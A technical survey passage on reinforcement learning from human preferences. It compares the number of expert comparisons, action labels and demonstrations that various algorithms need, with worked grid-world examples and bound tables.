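In a task without shared features, d is SA and g is of order ε/H, which gives the earlier bound of H²S²A²/ε² for an oracle that compares immediate rewards. One factor of SA looks avoidable here, because a learner could compare every state-action pair with one fixed pair until it knew each difference to within ε/2H. The errors over H steps would then reduce the policy's value by at most ε, and the learner would need on the order of H²SA/(α²ε²) answers. The bound has the extra factor because its proof also covers rewards with shared features.

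P2R requires a known link function whose slope never falls to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to determine, because the answers don't show how large the differences are. An error-free oracle caused the same problem in the lottery example. BSAD avoids the need for a link function by comparing batches of runs, and it outperformed P2R in the small lottery test.

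### Choosing which runs to compare

Zhan and colleagues collect all their runs before requesting any comparisons, so their learner never waits for an answer while it explores. They also give a separate algorithm for an expert who compares actions. Action comparisons could help if the values of two actions differ less than the returns of two complete runs, because the size of a large difference is hard to estimate from a Bradley–Terry oracle's answers.

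The standard measure of this problem is κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function. For a Bradley–Terry oracle and returns that differ by up to x, κ is 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ. This is about 5 if returns are at most 1, about 405 if each of 6 steps can earn 1 point, and nearly 500 million if there are 20 such steps.

Choosing the best runs to collect can be computationally intractable, even in small tasks. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, avoid this by adding random noise to the fitted reward and to the estimates of long-run value, then planning with the result. The noise makes the learner explore. The learner compares a run of its new policy with a run of the previous one, so the expert isn't shown two nearly identical runs of the same policy. It queries the expert only if two rewards drawn at random from its current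 distribution over rewards would disagree, on average, by more than a threshold τ about how much better one run is than the other.

The number of questions is at most of order d⁴γ⁴/τ², where d is now the number of features and γ² is κ plus the square of a limit on the size of the reward weights. Lowering τ reduces the total loss but increases the number of questions. Ignoring all other factors, over 10,000 rounds τ = 0.1 gives a total loss of order 1,000 and 100 questions. With τ = 0.01, the loss falls to 100 and the number of questions rises to 10,000, or one per round.

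*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also uses random rewards, but its version for finding a good final policy does not use the current estimate while exploring. It draws a reward from a distribution that varies most in the directions about which the answers have given the least information, and finds the best policy for that reward. It then compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous policy.

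A second algorithm in the same paper collects pairs of runs in batches and selects the most informative questions from each batch. Suppose the learner has just asked about two routes that differ only in climbing. The algorithm would next choose a pair that differs only in mud over one that differs by 0.9 in climbing and 0.1 in mud, because the latter would mostly repeat the first question. It stops selecting once the chosen questions are as informative as asking about every pair once. Over T rounds, the algorithm uses at most on the order of d log T batches, and several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time.

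The table gives upper bounds on the number of answers when d features determine the reward. It leaves out logarithms and assumes the features are scaled to a fixed size.

| Method | Answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| P2R | κ²d³/ε² | Keeping track of all candidate rewards |
| Zhan and colleagues | κ²d²/ε² | Choosing the runs has no known efficient solution |
| Wu and Sun, for an average loss of ε | γ⁴d⁵/ε² | Assumes that the features also determine the transitions |
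| *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first algorithm | κd³/ε² | Solving a new planning problem in every round |

The bound for PPS is H²SA/ε². With returns of at most 1, κd³ is below H²SA for up to 5 features on one 4 by 4 grid, and for up to about 50 features on 1,000 such grids. These break-even points ignore constants, so they show only how the advantage of a fitted reward grows with the number of states.

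Sekhari and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a learner needs order T questions to keep its total loss to order √T, so selecting questions can't reduce their order of growth under that requirement. In a test on CartPole with simulated preferences, however, the version that selected its questions earned the most reward and asked significantly fewer questions than the versions that did not. Each round used five runs from each of two policies, so counting only the questions understates how much the expert had to review.

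### Learning the reward everywhere

In the 4 by 4 grid, the best route depends on only 9 differences in points between cells that the learner can reach after the same number of moves. The learner also has a choice of moves in 9 cells, but estimating a difference takes more answers than finding the better move. In the cell where down is worth 2 points more than right, 16 answers are enough to identify the better move with 99% confidence, but estimating the difference to within half a point takes about 250.

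To plan well, a learner needs accurate rewards only around the states that good policies visit. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, consider the more demanding goal of learning a reward that predicts the expert's preference between any two runs. Such a reward is easier to reuse with a new agent or in a changed environment, but they note that learning it tends to require more queries than finding a good policy.

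The number of additional queries depends partly on whether the learner can choose each question based on earlier answers. The example task has 16 states, 2 actions and 6 steps, and any state can occur at any step. The table assumes that the oracle makes no errors and that the learner gets no lucky results in the duels.

| What the learner finds out | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The best action in every state at every step, by duels | 96 |
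| The order of all 32 rewards at each step, choosing questions as answers arrive | At least 708 |
| The same order, with all questions fixed in advance | 2,976 |

The last two figures are worst-case minimums. Even the full order isn't enough for planning, because it doesn't show how much to give up at one step for a gain at another.

Leaving out a single necessary comparison can make the error in the reward as large as the reward's whole range. Suppose two runs are next to each other in the expert's ranking, but the expert has never compared them. One possible reward gives almost all the points to the first run, and another gives almost all of them to the second. This result concerns the worst-case error in the reward, and a policy can still be optimal despite such an error if neither run is better than the route the policy takes.

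With a Bradley–Terry oracle, comparisons between nearly equal options are the most useful for estimating a reward. One comparison of two equal options gives about 25 times as much information about their difference in reward as one comparison of a pair where the better option wins 99% of the time. Drago and colleagues therefore try to compare each state-action pair with its nearest neighbour in the ranking. A learner that needs only a near-optimal policy should instead leave near-ties unresolved.

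Their bound for learning the reward everywhere is of order

S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

where V is p(1 − p) for the most one-sided comparison that the learner uses, p is the probability that the first option wins, and ε is the error in the reward at each step. Even with V at its highest possible value of 1/4, the formula in the proof gives about 14 million answers for a task with 3 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01.

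Tests on random tasks of this size suggest that planning needs far less accuracy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 7.5, which exceeds the largest possible return, the resulting policy still earned 3.572 on average, compared with 3.576 for the best policy. Choosing which questions to ask took 342 rounds at the loosest setting and 4,300 at the strictest. Each round includes at least 8 questions per step, so even 342 rounds require more than 2,700 answers for one step. With rewards of up to 5, the number of rounds rose to between 4,560 and 191,250, although the larger figure varied widely from task to task.

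### Recorded runs that miss the best route

A learner limited to existing recordings can't collect more data about a promising route. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) use a number C to measure how well the recordings cover the best policy. For each combination of step, state and action, they divide its probability under the best policy by its probability under the policy that produced the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

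Suppose the recordings come from a policy that moves right or down with equal probability in the 4 by 4 grid. If the best route runs down the left edge and along the bottom, C is 8, because only one recorded run in eight moves down on its first three steps. If the recorded policy moves down only 1% of the time, C is a million. A learner might still value that route correctly if it had learned the penalties for climbing and mud elsewhere in the grid. C doesn't account for this, and Ren and Xie note that weaker coverage conditions could replace C.

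Their method fits a reward to one score per run and prefers policies that look good even under a pessimistic reading of the data. It needs at most order H⁴C/ε² runs when each reward can be as large as 1, or H²C/ε² with returns scaled to at most 1. Having one score per run instead of one per step adds a factor of H, which Ren and Xie prove no method can avoid, even with two actions, deterministic transitions and C of at most 2. With comparisons between runs instead of scores, the upper bound depends on H and C in the same way but also includes factors for the link function.

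These bounds assume that the score of a run is the sum of its rewards. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded runs, or about a million for 20 steps, because a failure doesn't reveal which step went wrong. A learner with a simulator could avoid this by starting runs near the end and asking the oracle only about the remaining steps, as PPS does.

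### Reward models and DPO on the same comparisons

DPO fits a policy to the answers directly, so its data needs depend on the complexity of the policy instead of the reward. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches on the same n comparisons. They assume a Bradley–Terry oracle, a reward that is a weighted sum of d_R features, and a policy described by d_P parameters. The errors due to limited data are of order

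√(d_R/n) for the reward model, and d_P/(βn) for DPO

where β is the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. Both methods also have an error proportional to β, which more comparisons don't reduce. Setting β to √(d_P/n) balances DPO's two errors, and both are then of order √(d_P/n) if the reference policy is a fixed distance from the best one. The approach with fewer unknown numbers then has the better bound.

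In tasks with many steps, the reward model often has fewer parameters (d_R) than the policy (d_P). On one of the maps, the reward has 2 weights, one for climbing and one for mud, while a policy with a separate parameter for each cell has 9. By these formulas, DPO would need about 4.5 times as many comparisons as fitting the reward model on one map, and 4,500 times as many if it had to learn 1,000 maps separately. A policy that used shared features could narrow the gap. Nika and colleagues extend their analysis to tasks with several steps and no randomness partly because they expect the difference between d_R and d_P to be larger there.

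The advantage can disappear if the features are wrong. Suppose the expert also cares about traffic, which the reward model leaves out. The bound for the reward model then includes a constant error that remains however many comparisons the learner collects. DPO's corresponding error is proportional to β, so the learner can reduce it by lowering β, though this requires more comparisons.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for unlimited data. If the reward model can't represent the true reward but the policy class contains the best policy, DPO still finds that policy, while planning with the fitted reward may not. If instead the reward model is correct but the policy class is too limited, fitting a reward works better, because the learner can then search for the best policy in the class, while DPO selects the one that best reproduces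 the comparison answers. If the reward model and the policy class are both too limited, neither approach is better in general.

With limited data, fitting a reward model can also take fewer comparisons when only k of d features affect the reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives an error of order (k log d)/n for a reward model fitted to n comparisons by searching for the best k features. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because rewriting the reward in terms of the policy can hide that most weights are zero. For 5 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 35, so the reward model needs roughly 1/29 as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

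But searching through all sets of k features is slow. The usual shortcut, which penalises large weights, has a weaker guarantee of order √(k log d/n). In this example, this guarantee is better than d/n only up to about 29,000 comparisons.

### Question counts in small tasks

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) shows how few questions a learner may need if it already knows which rewards are possible. The paper tested a learner in grids of 8 by 8 and 15 by 15 cells, with walls and lava. The goal was in a random empty cell, and the learner had already computed the best policy for every possible goal. It had to find the simulated expert's goal by asking the expert which of two actions was better.

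The learner asked a question only when the answer was expected to improve its next decision by more than a set threshold. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be to the right or below, and the correct move is worth 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. The learner expects 0.7 without an answer and 0.9 with a reliable one, so it asks if the threshold is below 0.2.

The learner began to score above 0.5 with about 5 to 10 questions per run, depending on the threshold. This is close to what counting the possibilities suggests, since identifying one of 64 cells takes 6 error-free answers and identifying one of 225 takes 8. The number of questions does not include the work of computing all the policies beforehand, and a score above 0.5 does not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

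Myers and colleagues also ran a driving simulation with 22 people, who answered questions such as whether to slow down or change lanes. With their method, people answered 8.2 questions on average, compared with 10.3 when uncertainty triggered the questions and 8.8 when questions came at random. Driving speeds differed from people's preferences by an average of 8% with their method, compared with 15% and 11% for the other two. The learner had trained on 100 sets of driving preferences beforehand, so these counts again measure how many answers it takes to choose among known rewards.

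Direct comparisons between learners with and without a reward model are rare. PEPS beat the reward-fitting method DPS in the 20-state task of Xu and colleagues, but the rewards were random, so there were no shared features for a reward model to use.

The rater's quality affects both kinds of learner, but a reward model offers a way to represent it. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater by two numbers: how consistently the rater chooses the option they think is better, and λ, which measures how close their idea of the reward is to the true one. After learning from the rater's earlier comparisons, the learner draws two plausible rewards in each round, each paired with a plausible set of transition probabilities. It then computes a policy for each pair and has the rater compare one run of each policy.

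In simulations on two standard tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, the final policy improved with a more consistent or better-informed rater and with more earlier comparisons. The method also did better than DPS and another method that fits a reward, but that other method received none of the 1,000 earlier comparisons, so it did not learn from the same data.

The theory is a poor guide to how many answers a weak rater must give. If the rater errs 10% of the time, the published formula gives about 25 earlier comparisons as enough for a policy learned from them alone to have a 1% chance of missing its target. If the rater errs 50% of the time, the formula gives about 150, although such answers are no better than coin flips and contain no information. The formula also does not include the number of states and actions.

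More answers from the same rater can't correct that rater's settled misconceptions either. In this model, the rater's weight for each feature differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. With λ = 50, the value in the main comparison, even unlimited answers from one rater would leave an uncertainty of up to about 0.02 in each weight. Using four raters with independent misconceptions would halve that uncertainty.

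## Comparisons and expert action labels, query for query

An expert who can say which of two moves is better can often name the right move directly. Learning from these action labels is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the expert performs the task several times and the learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. Neither labels nor comparisons require a reward function, so the choice between them depends on how many answers each method requires, how long each answer takes and how often the answers are wrong.

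A well-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that the learner trains on states the expert visits, but a single mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a simple estimate of the damage in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, each worth 1 point, and earns nothing from its first mistake onward. It loses about 4.9 points per run. If it could recover from every mistake and lost only 1 point each time, it would lose 0.1 points per run.

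DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, tries to prevent this by collecting labels in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The learner makes a run with its current policy. In some versions, the expert takes some of the actions.
2. The expert names the right action in every state of that run.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones, fits a new policy and repeats the process.

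### What one answer is worth

An expert label identifies one of A actions, so it carries at most log₂ A bits, while a comparison carries at most one bit. If there are only two actions, such as down and right, the two kinds of query are equivalent, because knowing which action is better also identifies the best one.

Finding the best of 16 actions takes 15 comparisons, even if every answer is correct, although an expert label naming that action carries only up to 4 bits. Most of the information in a comparison is about the order of the inferior actions, which the learner doesn't need. If all 16 actions are equally likely to be best, comparing two of them gives a full bit about their order but only 1/8 of a bit about which action is best, because 14 times out of 16 the best action isn't in the pair. With A actions, one error-free label can therefore replace up to A − 1 comparisons.

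Errors can widen the difference. Suppose labels and comparisons are both right 75% of the time, and the learner wants 99% confidence in the best of 16 actions. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 15 actions, two matching labels are strong evidence, and the learner needs about 3 labels on average. If every wrong label names the same rival, the task is as hard as deciding between two actions and takes about 10 labels. With comparisons, the learner needs at least 94, according to the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues. Assuming equal accuracy is generous to labels, however, since picking the best of 16 actions may be harder than judging between two.

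### Labels in the grid

In the 4 by 4 grid, a learner that uses expert labels needs them only in the choice cells on the best route. It queries the expert in the top-left cell, makes the move the expert names, and queries again in the next choice cell. Of the 20 routes, 2 have 3 choice cells, 6 have 4 and 12 have 5. If every route is equally likely to be the best, the learner needs 4.5 labels on average, all of which a single demonstration would provide.

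Comparisons can match this if the expert judges each move by its prospects under best play, because the learner can then ask "right or down?" in the same 3 to 5 cells and get the same answers. Backward learning with PPS takes 9 comparisons in this grid because its oracle judges the runs it sees instead of looking ahead to best play, so the learner has to work out the best move in every cell, starting from the end.

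The same is true when answers are right only 75% of the time. For 99% confidence in up to 5 cells, the early-stopping rule takes at most 12 answers per cell on average, or 60 in total, compared with 126 for the backward method. With more actions, the number of queries depends on the form of the answer. If every choice cell offered 16 moves and the expert made no errors, the learner would need up to 5 labels, up to 75 comparisons of prospects, or 135 comparisons of shown outcomes.

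The backward method asks more questions, but it also finds a good move in every cell. A learner that has asked only along the best route doesn't know what to do if it starts elsewhere or something pushes it off course.

### How demonstrations scale with states and horizon

When moves have random results, the learner can end up in a state that no demonstration covered. Suppose that it has N demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. The learner's run follows the same probabilities as the expert's until it reaches an unfamiliar state. If the expert visits a state with probability p, the chance that it is missing from the demonstrations and then turns up in a new run is p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than 1/(eN), where e is about 2.72. With returns of at most 1, the learner's expected loss is therefore at most

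S / (eN)

For the 20-state, 5-step task used to test PEPS, 74 demonstrations (370 labels) would bring this below 0.1.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of order SH²/N, where S is the number of states at each step and each reward is at most 1. If we scale returns to at most 1 and let S be the total number of states across all steps, the bound becomes S/N. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, because one label identifies the right action however many there are. If the expert sometimes acts at random and the learner only has to match the expert's average return, the bound grows by a factor of log N.

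The lower limit applies even to a learner that can question the expert in every state it visits, so DAgger can't improve on behavioural cloning in the worst case. But this is a limit on runs, not on questions. An error-free expert never has to label the same state twice, so a learner that asks only in unlabelled states needs at most S labels, which is 20 in the example instead of 370. If it used comparisons of prospects instead, it would need at most S(A − 1) of them. The PPS expression H²SA/ε² comes to 100,000 for the same task with two actions, mainly because it allows for noisy answers and near-ties.

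A learner that knows where actions lead needs fewer demonstrations, because it can plan a way back after reaching an unfamiliar state. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that copies the expert in familiar states and elsewhere tries to match how often the expert visits each state. With S states, H steps and N demonstrations, its error is at most of order SH^1.5/N, and no method can improve the dependence on H. For a task with 100 steps, the method needs roughly a tenth of the demonstrations required without knowing where actions lead.

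Their paper also compares imitation, which takes order SH²/ε runs, with learning from rewards, which takes order H³SA/ε². If ε is measured as a fraction of the largest possible return, learning from rewards takes A/ε times as many runs, which is 20 times as many for two actions and ε = 0.1. However, the imitator only has to match the expert, while the learner that sees rewards has to find a near-optimal policy.

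### Copying with a limited set of policies

A learner can transfer labels between states if it chooses from a limited set of policies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider a set of B policies that includes the expert's. They prove that behavioural cloning loses at most order

R ln B / N

where R is the largest possible return, provided that the learner picks the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Earlier analyses had an extra factor of H. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the length of the run, longer runs did not make cloning worse.

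The grid has 512 policies, and ln 512 is about 6.2. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression gives 62 demonstrations, although one is enough in a grid without randomness. The number of demonstrations can still depend on the horizon H through ln B. If the learner uses a separate set of policies for each step, the sizes of those sets multiply, so ln B grows in proportion to H.

DAgger's bound is of order μH ln B/N, where μ, the task's recoverability, is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In driving, μ is small if the worst mistake is drifting out of a lane, since the driver can usually steer back, and large if a mistake can send the car off a cliff. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, questioning the expert during learning cannot improve on cloning, even when mistakes are easy to correct.

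That result charges the learner for labels on complete runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their method, STAGGER, makes a run with the current policy, picks one state from it at random, asks for one label and updates the policy immediately. After n labels, its loss is at most

μH (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n

With n labels from demonstrations, cloning has a bound of order RH ln B/n. STAGGER therefore does better when a single mistake loses only a small fraction of the return.

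An interactive label may take more effort than one from a demonstration, because the expert has to judge an unfamiliar situation out of context. If it takes C times the effort, STAGGER is still better when C is well below R/μ. In a task where returns are at most 1 and no mistake lowers the return by more than 0.1, R/μ is 10. STAGGER also requires a run for every label, so it needs fewer labels but more steps.

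In tests on four simulated robots, with runs of 1,000 steps and a trained network as the expert, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The benefit was smaller on the two easier robots. Li and Zhang also propose a combined method that first uses existing demonstrations to rule out policies, then requests labels. They construct a task in which this method takes significantly less expert effort than using demonstrations or requested labels alone.

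### Replacing labels with exploration

The number of labels can fall much further if the learner is allowed to explore extensively. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL*, assume that the expert's value in each state is a weighted sum of d known features. Their algorithm, DELPHI, has to find the weights:

1. It picks the most optimistic weights that fit all the labels so far.
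2. It makes runs, and in each state it looks for an action whose reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current one.
3. If no action fits, the weights must be wrong. It asks the expert for a label in that state and uses the label to rule them out.
4. If it completes enough runs without a mismatch, it returns the policy that it has been following.

Each label adds a constraint that the earlier ones did not imply, and only a limited number of such constraints are possible with d weights. DELPHI therefore needs order d ln(b/ε) labels, where b bounds the size of the weights, regardless of the horizon. Any method with a reasonable amount of exploration needs at least order √d labels.

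However, the number of steps is of order d²H⁵Ab⁴/ε⁴. With 5 features, 6 steps, 2 actions, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two expressions give about 12 labels and 4 billion steps. DELPHI must also be able to return to the previous state and try another action. Most importantly, it observes rewards, so a learner that has only the expert's answers can't use it.

### When the learner cannot follow the advice

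Correct expert advice may not help if the learner's set of policies doesn't include the best one. Suppose a learner in the grid can only go right until it hits the edge and then down, or down until it hits the edge and then right. The expert says the best first move is down, because the best route starts down and then zigzags. But going all the way down first may be the worst route in the grid, so the correct advice can lead the learner to the wrong choice. A single comparison of the two available routes would show which is better.

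*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how much harder learning can be when the learner's set of policies doesn't contain the optimal one. The learner sees the optimal value of every action in each state it visits, which is enough to answer any question about labels or comparisons of prospects there. If the set contains the optimal policy, the number of runs needed grows only with fixed powers of ln B, H and 1/ε. If it doesn't, the number needed in the worst case is at least of the order of the set's spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any task without randomness. With 2 actions and 20 steps, the spanning capacity can be about a million.

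The lower bound holds even if the set includes a policy that earns as much reward as the optimal one but chooses different actions in some states. Switching between labels and comparisons of prospects can't avoid this bound, because the optimal values already contain the information that both provide.

### Asking for labels selectively

AURORA requests a comparison only when more than one action could still be the best. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to expert action labels. SAGE, its method for one-step problems, predicts how likely the expert is to name each action. It requests a label only if the gap between the two highest probabilities is smaller than a fixed multiple of the prediction's uncertainty. If that multiple is 2 and the uncertainty is 0.1, SAGE requests a label when the gap is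 0.15 but not when it is 0.3.

The table compares the two bounds for one decision per round, leaving out logarithms. As before, d is the eluder dimension, β grows with the error of the prediction method, and T_ε is the number of rounds with near-ties.

| | Labels (SAGE) | Comparisons (AURORA) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in clear cases | βd/ε² | A³β³d²/ε² |
| Questions in near-ties | T_ε | T_ε²β/A |

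Much of the difference comes from AURORA's proof rather than from the use of comparisons. With uniform draws throughout, only an extra factor of A² would remain in clear cases. Sekhari and colleagues consider some extra dependence on A reasonable because each question involves one of about A² pairs of actions. Also, ε for labels is the expert's lead in probability for one action over the next, while ε for comparisons is a difference in value.

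Asking the expert for labels during learning helps far more when the expert makes random errors. An expert who errs 25% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in only about one run in 315, so demonstrations rarely show the later part of the right route. In the multi-step setting, Sekhari and colleagues prove that a learner with only demonstrations may need a number of them that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their interactive method, RAVIOLI, avoids this by taking the action it estimates to be correct and asking for a label in the next state. This is consistent with the log N result for random experts, because that result only requires the learner to do as well as the expert does with errors, while here the learner has to do as well as the expert would without them.

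States where the expert's top actions are nearly tied raise RAVIOLI's bound only if they lie on the path an error-free expert would take. On CartPole, RAVIOLI performed as well as methods that queried the expert in every state, with significantly fewer queries.

A learner can also choose where to start a demonstration. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the task except for its rewards. It keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, so this method belongs with the reward models. It asks where the expert's action should reveal most about whether the learner's current choices are right. The expert follows an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two actions:

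P(expert takes a) ∝ e^(κ Q⋆(s, a))

where a larger κ means a more reliable expert. The bound on the average number of labels is

4 ln 3 · S²A³(A − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−κ(1 − γ)ε))²)

where γ is the discount factor. For 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, this is more than 2 billion even with the last factor at its most favourable value of 1. The experiments needed far fewer. In a 10 by 10 grid with two possible starting cells, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited cells had no remaining loss after 50 labels, averaged over 16 random grids.

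Bajgar and colleagues also tested an older method that asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One grid contained a "jail" cell with no way out, where every action was equally bad and the expert chose at random. The older method kept asking for demonstrations from that cell and learned nothing useful, while their own methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

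### Doing better than the expert

If an expert has a bad habit, a learner trained on the expert's action labels will pick it up, but one trained on comparisons may not. In the earlier grid cell, moving right is worth 4 points and moving down is worth 6, but only 3 if the expert plays badly afterwards. Suppose this expert always moves down.

| What the learner does | Points |
|---|---|
| Copies the expert's labels throughout | 3 |
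| Takes the move that is better under the expert's later play (right) | 4 |
| Moves down and continues as well as possible | 6 |

AURORAE compares moves by the return each one earns when the expert plays from then on, so if the answers are truthful, it learns to move right and earns 4 points, 1 more than the expert.

Sekhari and colleagues include this gain in their bound. AURORAE's total shortfall relative to the expert is at most its losses from learning, minus the sum over all the states that it visits of

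max Q^πₑ(s, a) − V^πₑ(s)

where πₑ is the expert's policy and the maximum runs over all actions. This advantage term is zero if the expert already takes the best action, given its own later play, and positive otherwise. In the example it is 4 − 3 = 1. DAgger has no such term, so it can't guarantee an improvement however bad the expert is. Earlier imitation methods could also outperform the expert, but they had to see rewards as well as the expert's actions.

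AURORAE still misses the best result, 6 points, because it evaluates the first move under the expert's bad continuation. PPS would find that result by correcting the later move before comparing earlier moves.

The improvement depends on a strong assumption, that the expert ranks actions by their true consequences under the expert's own policy. In the example, the expert has to know that they will play badly after moving down, yet still move down whenever they act. A person with that much insight might change the habit, and then their action label would be right too. If the person's comparisons reflect the same habit as their actions, they will prefer down, and the learner gains nothing from the comparisons. The assumption is more natural when the expert is a fixed program, because the learner can try each move, let the program finish the run and have someone compare the results. It may also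 hold for people who can recognise good play but can't produce it under time pressure.

A learner trained on an expert's action labels can outperform the expert when the expert's errors are random. Suppose an expert moves down 75% of the time in a cell where moving down is worth 6 points and moving right is worth 4. The expert earns 5.5 points on average, while a learner that follows the majority of the labels earns 6.

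### Tests with both kinds of feedback

In a 2012 paper, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on simulated control tasks. An existing method tried every action from a sample of states and trained a classifier on the one that did best, which amounts to learning from labels. Their version trained on preferences between pairs of actions, so it could also use information about the inferior actions and learn from states where only some actions had been tried. The results favoured preferences. But both kinds of feedback came from simulated runs, and labelling a state required trying every action there. An expert who knows the right action doesn't need those trials, so the test can't show which kind of question makes better use of an expert's time.

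An expert's label has an even larger information advantage over a comparison when actions are continuous, as a robot's often are. Suppose a steering angle can be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the expert always prefers the option closer to the ideal one. Finding the ideal angle to within 0.05 takes 5 comparisons, each of which halves the range. A robot arm with 7 joints would take 35, one joint at a time. An accurate label gives the steering angle, or all 7 joint values, in one query.

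Human labels are rarely that accurate, however. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, argue that flexible policies overfit when they treat a noisy label as an exact target, while a single comparison leaves most possible actions unconstrained. Their method, CLIC, interprets each correction as a set of acceptable actions and narrows the set as more corrections arrive. In simulations and on real robots, it was competitive with the best existing methods when corrections were accurate, and much more robust when they were noisy or incomplete, or gave only a direction. These results concern how to use an answer once the learner has it, and don't establish whether a person could have answered a different question faster or more reliably.

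The way a learner collects labels from people can also make those labels worse. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) had human drivers teach a car to weave between parked vehicles. In ordinary DAgger, control switches back and forth between the person and the learner, so the driver may turn the wheel and see no immediate effect. In HG-DAgger, the driver takes over when the car seems in danger and keeps control until it is safe, and the system records labels only during that time.

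Each method started with 10,000 labels from demonstrations and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, judged by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the drivers' labels had become less accurate.

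### When a label is worth its time

The number of answers matters less to an expert than the time they take. Let t_L and t_C be the average times for a label and a comparison. For errors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the one-state problem extends to labels. If a label is right with probability q and the most common wrong label has probability w, the average evidence in one label is

D_L = (q − w) · ln(q/w)

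With two actions this equals D_C, the evidence in a comparison of the same accuracy. Settling one state takes about ln(1/δ)/D_L labels, or A − 1 times ln(1/δ)/D_C comparisons with the champion procedure. Labels therefore take less time overall if

t_L / t_C < (A − 1) · (S_C / S_L) · (D_L / D_C)

where S_C and S_L are the numbers of states in which the learner has to ask for comparisons and labels. The formula is approximate, because it ignores the slightly higher confidence that each state needs when there are more of them.

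The table gives the break-even value of t_L/t_C when the learner asks for comparisons and action labels in the same states. Comparisons are right 75% of the time, and every wrong label is the same rival action.

| Actions | Labels right 90% | Labels right 75% | Labels right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 48 | 15 | 2.2 |

With two actions and labels that are right 60% of the time, a label is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a seventh as long as a comparison. With 16 actions, it can take twice as long as a comparison. These limits are higher if the wrong labels are spread over several rival actions. In the 4 by 4 grid, comparisons of shown outcomes cover 9 cells and labels cover an average of 4.5, so at equal accuracy a label can take twice as long as a comparison.

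Labels may well be less accurate than comparisons when there are many actions. In the model that Bajgar and colleagues use, with κ = 1 and 15 rivals that are each 2 points worse than the best action, the expert names the best action only 33% of the time, but would choose it in 88% of comparisons with a single rival. Even so, one label is worth about 5.6 comparisons, because each comparison covers only one rival.

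The time per answer can vary just as widely. If a car records 10 labels per second, 2,000 labels take 200 seconds of driving. An expert who watched two drives of that length one after the other would spend 400 seconds on a single comparison. But many of the driving labels would be almost identical and share the same errors, so the formula would overstate their value. The formula also fails when the expert has a settled misconception, because collecting more answers of either kind can't correct it.

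To apply the formula to people, an experimenter would have to measure the time and accuracy of both kinds of answer with the same people on the same task. The human studies described here don't provide all four numbers. In the driving study by Myers and colleagues, 22 people answered comparisons but didn't label the same decisions. The drivers in the HG-DAgger study gave labels but no comparisons. Sekhari and colleagues motivate their use of comparisons by tasks in which people find it hard to recommend the exact action. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of human answers. Accuracy is probably more important to measure than time, since with two actions, a drop in label accuracy from 75% to 60% shifts the break-even point as much as making each label take nearly seven times as long.
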